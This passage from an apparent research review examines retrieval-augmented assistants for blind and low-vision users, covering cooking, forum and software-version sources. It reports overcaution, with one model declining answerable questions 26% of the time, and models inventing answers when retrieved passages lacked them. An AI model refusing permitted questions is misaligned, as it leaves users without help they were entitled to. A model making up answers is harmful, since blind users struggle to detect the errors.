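But an assistant that uses ordinary sources can also get non-visual information from its user. *AROMA* (Ning, Seo and colleagues, 2025) describes a cooking assistant for blind and low-vision people that works from an ordinary video recipe. Users supply what the video leaves out by telling the assistant what they can feel, smell or taste, and it combines this with the recipe and the view from a wearable camera. The experiment should exclude conversations like this at first, along with cameras and special shortcuts, so that only the text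 of the advice varies.

The test should include tasks beyond butter, such as separating an egg, setting a lamp timer and adding page numbers in Word, because the best sources for cooking, household devices and software are probably different. Before the test, someone should record which tasks the collection covers. Otherwise a poor result could mean either that retrieval doesn't help or that the collection had nothing on the task.

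The model should also answer each prompt more than once, because its answers vary. *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, a test on guidelines for mouth cancer, is a useful example. It put 50 questions to each of six models three times. In a second experiment, each base model answered with and without access to the guidelines, and an automated judge scored the answers without being told which were which.

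An automated judge wouldn't be enough, so blind and low-vision people should read the answers first, without knowing which prompt produced them, and mark the earliest step they couldn't carry out. This is fairly quick, so it could cover hundreds of questions. It would also measure how often ordinary advice needs sight and how far each remedy reduces that, which nobody has measured yet.

People should then try to follow a subset of the answers, because advice can sound good and still fail. A researcher should be able to check whether they succeeded, for example by seeing that a yolk has no white on it or that a lamp comes on at seven. The researcher would step in only to prevent an injury and would count that attempt as a failure. Each participant would do each task only once, since someone who has just separated an egg no longer needs the instructions. The versions would rotate among participants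 so that every task is tested with every prompt. Results for people with no sight and people with some sight should be reported separately, because a hint about brightness could help people with some sight but not those with none.

A trial of eight or twelve people would be too small. If 40% of attempts succeeded with the accessibility instruction and 60% with disability-aware retrieval, researchers would need about 97 attempts with each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Fifty people could provide these by each doing 12 short tasks, two with every version. The exact number would depend on how much participants and tasks differ, and a smaller improvement would take many more attempts to detect. If recruits are hard to find, the researchers could drop the plain prompt from the practical tasks, because they would already know from the reading stage how often it fails.

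## What happens when the sources are missing, dated or wrong for the user?

An assistant can only look up a technique if somebody has recorded it. Huh and colleagues built collections on cooking and crafts, but report that resources are limited for less common tasks, such as assembling furniture or planting. The desk organiser in the study by Padma Reddy and colleagues showed that blind people could use help with furniture in particular.

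### Tasks with few sources

If a blind gardener asks Vid2Coach how far apart to plant tulip bulbs, and the three closest passages are about arranging tulips in a vase, the system still passes them to the model. The result then depends on whether the model replies "I don't know".

In *DeclineCraft*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) tested 27 models on gaps of this kind. They built a collection of passages from a March 2025 version of a guide to the video game Minecraft, then asked 300 questions about things the guide covered only later. One question was how many armour points copper horse armour provides, when the passages listed only leather, iron, gold and diamond. One model correctly replied that the passages didn't contain the answer, but another said copper horse armour didn't exist in the game.

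In 38 of 40 combinations of model and settings, models were significantly more likely to respond that they lacked the answer when they were given five retrieved passages than when they were given none. Newer and larger models weren't reliably better at this. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reported an earlier test that seems to point the other way. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to answer 84% of questions without retrieval and 52% with it. Some of that drop was an improvement, because the passages often contained the answer. When they didn't, the models still often gave a wrong answer instead of declining.

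Household questions may be especially risky. In *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), most models declined to answer when passages were incomplete, but they often made something up if general knowledge seemed to be enough. A question about tulip bulbs seems to fit that pattern, because the model can write fluent gardening advice without the passages, and that advice will probably assume the gardener can see.

Huh and colleagues suggest several remedies but tested none of them. One is to broaden the search by splitting a specific question into more general ones, or by swapping a tool or ingredient for a similar one. Someone fitting a shelf might then get a blind woodworker's method for lining up screw holes by touch. But broader searches could also make models overconfident. When Thakur and colleagues used software to rewrite the questions and re-rank the results, all 12 models they tested became less likely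 to flag a gap. The assistant should tell the user when it borrows a technique from another task.

Another suggestion is a simple platform where blind and low-vision people could exchange techniques, along with software agents that search for relevant documents and check their credibility. The system could also pass hard questions to therapists or other blind people and learn from their replies. However, one man in the Vid2Coach trial said human help was too expensive for daily life. While cooking with his usual aids, he called Aira five times and finally asked a human agent to watch the video and talk him through it. This helped, but he said a call gets expensive after five minutes.

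For now, the best approach is probably to check the retrieved passages before answering. Joren and colleagues had models judge whether the retrieved text contained enough information to answer the question, and the best model's judgements matched human labels on 93% of 115 difficult examples. Combining this kind of judgement with the answering model's confidence raised the share of correct answers among the questions it answered by 2–10%. For blind users, the check would have to determine whether the passages contain enough information for someone who can't see. If they don't, the assistant can say so, offer any general technique it has and suggest a person to ask.

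### Scattered and outdated advice

Forums where blind people help each other could fill some of the gaps. The 14 people interviewed for *Finding the Signal in the Noise* turned to them first for computer problems, and valued answers from people who had faced the same problem. But ten said solutions were scattered over several posts, and listening to a thread of 20 posts could take 25 to 30 minutes. Eight participants kept notes to put the steps together.

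The first answer in a thread may also be wrong for the person reading it. One man was following a thread about a JAWS script error, and the first reply looked like the solution. The next person said it worked only on older versions, and someone else gave different instructions for Windows 11. Another participant said such warnings are sometimes "slipped into the middle of a reply", where they don't sound like the main point.

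Suppose a user asks, "JAWS won't read my message list. How do I fix it?" An assistant that read the whole thread could save the user half an hour, but retrieval usually picks out individual passages and can easily miss the correction.

| Invented post | Similarity to the question |
|---|---|
| Post 2: "If JAWS won't read the message list, reinstall the script." | 0.88 |
| Post 5: quotes post 2 in full and adds "Thanks!" | 0.85 |
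| Post 7: quotes post 2 in full and asks about calendars | 0.79 |
| Post 12: "On Windows 11 you have to use the other menu." | 0.48 |
| Post 9: "No, that only works on older versions." | 0.35 |

A system that takes the top three results gets the same fix three times and no warning. The correction scores lowest because it uses "that" instead of naming what the question is about. The model may also mistake the quotations for three people agreeing. Quoting like this is common on the forums, and 12 of the 14 participants mentioned it.

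Other kinds of document have similar problems. *Three Sides of Retrieval* (2026) describes how a search may return one or two passages from the middle of a long section and miss the conditions at the end. *Beyond Top-K* (2026) found that when software cut a financial document into 800-character pieces, 67% of the pieces with figures had lost the unit, such as millions of dollars. Copying the unit onto each piece almost solved that problem. But about 28% of the pieces still couldn't be matched to a year, whatever their size, because the document gave the year only once for a table that ran over many pages. A forum thread has the same problem when a user mentions their version of JAWS only in the first post.

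One partial remedy is to include some surrounding text when computing a passage's embedding, which generally improved searches across a collection in *Beyond Chunk-Then-Embed* (2026). For forums, it would also make sense to store each correction with the post it corrects, so that the system always retrieves them together.

Software versions need more than this, because passages about different versions can be almost identical. Stuhlmann, Mathitharan and colleagues (2025), in *VersionRAG*, give the example of a question about version 2.0 of a programming tool. Ordinary retrieval ranked the 2.0 page last of seven, because the later pages described a setting that 2.0 didn't have. They tested four models on 869 questions about software documentation. Ordinary retrieval got 34% to 58% right, and their system, which tracks versions and the changes between them, got 84% to 94%. Much of the gain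 came from filtering the passages by version, which alone gave 85.5% with one model, compared with 40.5% for ordinary retrieval.

AskEase already detects which version of a program its user is running, so it could apply a filter like this if every passage had a version label. Forum posts would be harder to label than official documentation because many don't mention a version. An answer may also depend on the versions of the screen reader, Windows and the browser. Stuhlmann and colleagues tracked only one version per document, though they expect more filters would be easy to add.

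The forums could help by adding labels themselves. Kodandaram and colleagues propose a browser extension that would turn threads into questions and step-by-step answers and keep the warnings. They also want forums to show when the original poster has confirmed a fix and where it applies, such as "works only on JAWS 2024, Windows 11". Eight participants liked the question-and-answer format, and one wanted unsolved threads marked "no solution" so he could stop looking. The extension is only a proposal so far.

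Cooking advice dates more slowly because butter still browns the same way, but cookers change. "Turn the dial to five o'clock" doesn't help someone whose hob has a flat touch panel.

### Advice that suits someone else

A current and correct technique can still be wrong for the person asking. Three people in the Vid2Coach studies were all totally blind, so a search based on level of vision would return the same techniques for each of them.

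| Participant | Years at current level of vision | Years of cooking experience |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher of blind students, aged 29 | 27 | 18 |
| Vocational rehabilitation teacher, aged 40 | 5 | 30 |
| Massage therapist, aged 37 | 5 | 1–2 |

The 29-year-old cook who disliked resources aimed at blind people probably wouldn't want a beginner's guide to eggs Benedict. The massage therapist, who separated eggs for the first time in the trial, might well want one. The rehabilitation teacher had decades of experience before he reached his current level of vision, so he may need to know how to judge a sauce without sight, but not what it should be like.

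He also pointed out that people who have recently lost their sight may be afraid of heat or of spilling things, and that a therapist can adjust a recipe to make it less stressful. An experienced blind cook might advise holding a hand above the pan to judge how hot it is, but someone who is frightened of the stove may give up when told to do that.

People who have recently lost only some of their sight may need different techniques from people who are totally blind. A dark chopping board under a pale onion can help someone with low vision, but a totally blind cook has no reason to mention it in a video. Touch isn't always reliable either, because diabetes, a common cause of sight loss, can also dull feeling in the fingers.

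Vid2Coach includes cooking experience in its search, but total years can mislead. One woman in the therapist study had cooked for 30 years but was new to baking, so her therapist gave her more frequent instructions. A question about the task itself, such as "Have you made meringue before?", would have revealed her inexperience. The system could also ask once whether the user has lost their sight recently and whether heat worries them, then save the answers. When it still can't tell what would suit someone, it can offer two methods, such as lifting out an egg yolk by hand or using an egg separator, which adds one sentence to the instructions.

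### Finding out that the advice is wrong

A sighted person who reads "press the Share button at the top" can see at once whether there is one, but a blind person may have to go through the whole window with a screen reader to find out that there isn't. One woman interviewed by Kodandaram and colleagues said she has to try each step, wait for the screen reader to respond and sometimes undo the step to be sure. Another participant repeated an AI's instructions for a JAWS setting two or three times, thinking he had missed something, before he decided they were wrong.

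People miss errors even when they check carefully. Garg and colleagues cite a study in which blind and low-vision people using an app to identify common foods caught only half of its mistakes, even after several attempts, possibly because the packages were similar in shape and size. Some people with low vision can check more easily. Participants in *NavSight in the Wild* (2026), a study of an app that highlights objects outdoors, noticed errors by comparing the highlights with what they could see.

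Links to sources can help. Stuhlmann and colleagues recommend showing the source and version of every retrieved passage. The software can copy the link from its collection, which avoids the invented links that general-purpose assistants sometimes produce. But a link isn't always practical to use. *Beyond Alternative Text* (2026) describes a system that keeps the original scientific document with its answers, but warns that this doesn't show a blind reader can practically check an answer against it. A link to a ten-minute cooking video has the same problem. It would be better to link to the relevant moment and read out the sentence that supports the advice.

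The wording of the link matters too. Seven of the people Kodandaram and colleagues interviewed had trouble with forum links labelled "here" or "more", because a screen reader announces only those words. With a label like "Post by a JAWS 2024 user on Windows 11", they could judge whether the source was worth opening.

Nine participants wanted AI tools to be open about their limits. One said she would prefer an honest "I don't know" to a wrong answer that sounds convincing. Another wanted to hear which version of JAWS an answer was for. Too much caution would also be a burden, because a blind user who gets a needless "I don't know" has to go back to the forums. In *LIT-RAGBench*, Claude Sonnet 4 was good at declining questions it couldn't answer, but it also had the highest rate of declining unnecessarily, at 26%, compared with 6.5% for GPT-5.

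Comparing several answers may also help. *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (2025) proposes showing blind users where AI descriptions of the same picture disagree, as a sign of possible error. This seems less promising for practical advice, because three models could easily give the same visual cue, such as that butter is ready when it is golden brown.

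A check inside each step is probably the most useful of these measures, because it doesn't require the user to trust the source. If the second of eight steps is wrong and the user finds out only at the end, the six steps after it were wasted and may need undoing. An instruction that ends "you should hear 'Sorted oldest to newest'" lets the user catch the mistake straight away, provided that the program announces this. Steps that can't be undone need a check beforehand, such as feeling for eggshell before adding the egg to the mixture.

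### Consent and credit

The people who could fill these gaps may not want a company or a research team to reuse their posts. Huh and colleagues list the web addresses of their sources and plan to release the collection, but they don't mention asking permission from the blind people who made the videos. Researchers often don't have to ask. *A Dataset for Crucial Object Recognition in Blind and Low-Vision Individuals' Navigation* (2024) notes that US federal rules exempt the collection of existing public data from ethics review. Its researchers still contacted the uploaders of the videos they used to credit them and ask for permission.

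No published study seems to have asked members of blind forums how they feel about AI systems using their posts. The nearest evidence is *Contributing to Accessibility Datasets* (2023), which interviewed 13 blind people about sharing their study data in a public AI dataset and concluded that such projects should be more open about how the data gets used. It mentions the risk that someone could use data about disabled people to build a biased hiring system. Forum posts carry a similar risk, since a post about JAWS under someone's real name suggests that they are blind.

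In *AccessShare*, Kamikubo and Lee (2024) worked with ten blind people who collected pictures at home with smart glasses. Blind contributors can't look through their pictures before sharing them, so the researchers built an interface for inspecting the data and discussed with participants how consent and control should work. Written tips are easier to check because the author can read them with a screen reader, but video makers may still need help finding out what else their kitchen camera recorded.

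Disability organisations could also build collections themselves. For *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), three of them, including a Kenyan organisation of people with vision impairments, each chose and described 400 photographs showing how they wanted AI to portray their members. The Kenyan group wanted pictures of blind students in education and careers, to counter the belief that schooling them is pointless. A similar group could decide which cooking or repair techniques to share. In that project, though, one person rated the AI's pictures on behalf of each community, and one person would be a poor judge of whether a technique suits both an expert and someone who lost their sight last month.

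Crediting people for their forum posts would help users as well as the people credited. One woman told Kodandaram and colleagues that she prefers forums because "there are human beings" there who have experienced the problem. An assistant that merges their posts into an anonymous answer hides that experience. With the author's permission, it could say that a method comes from a totally blind cook with 20 years' experience, which would also help the listener judge whether the method suits them.

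Authors should be able to withdraw their tips. A developer can delete a withdrawn tip from a retrieval collection, and the assistant will stop finding it, but removing it from a model that has already trained on it is much harder.
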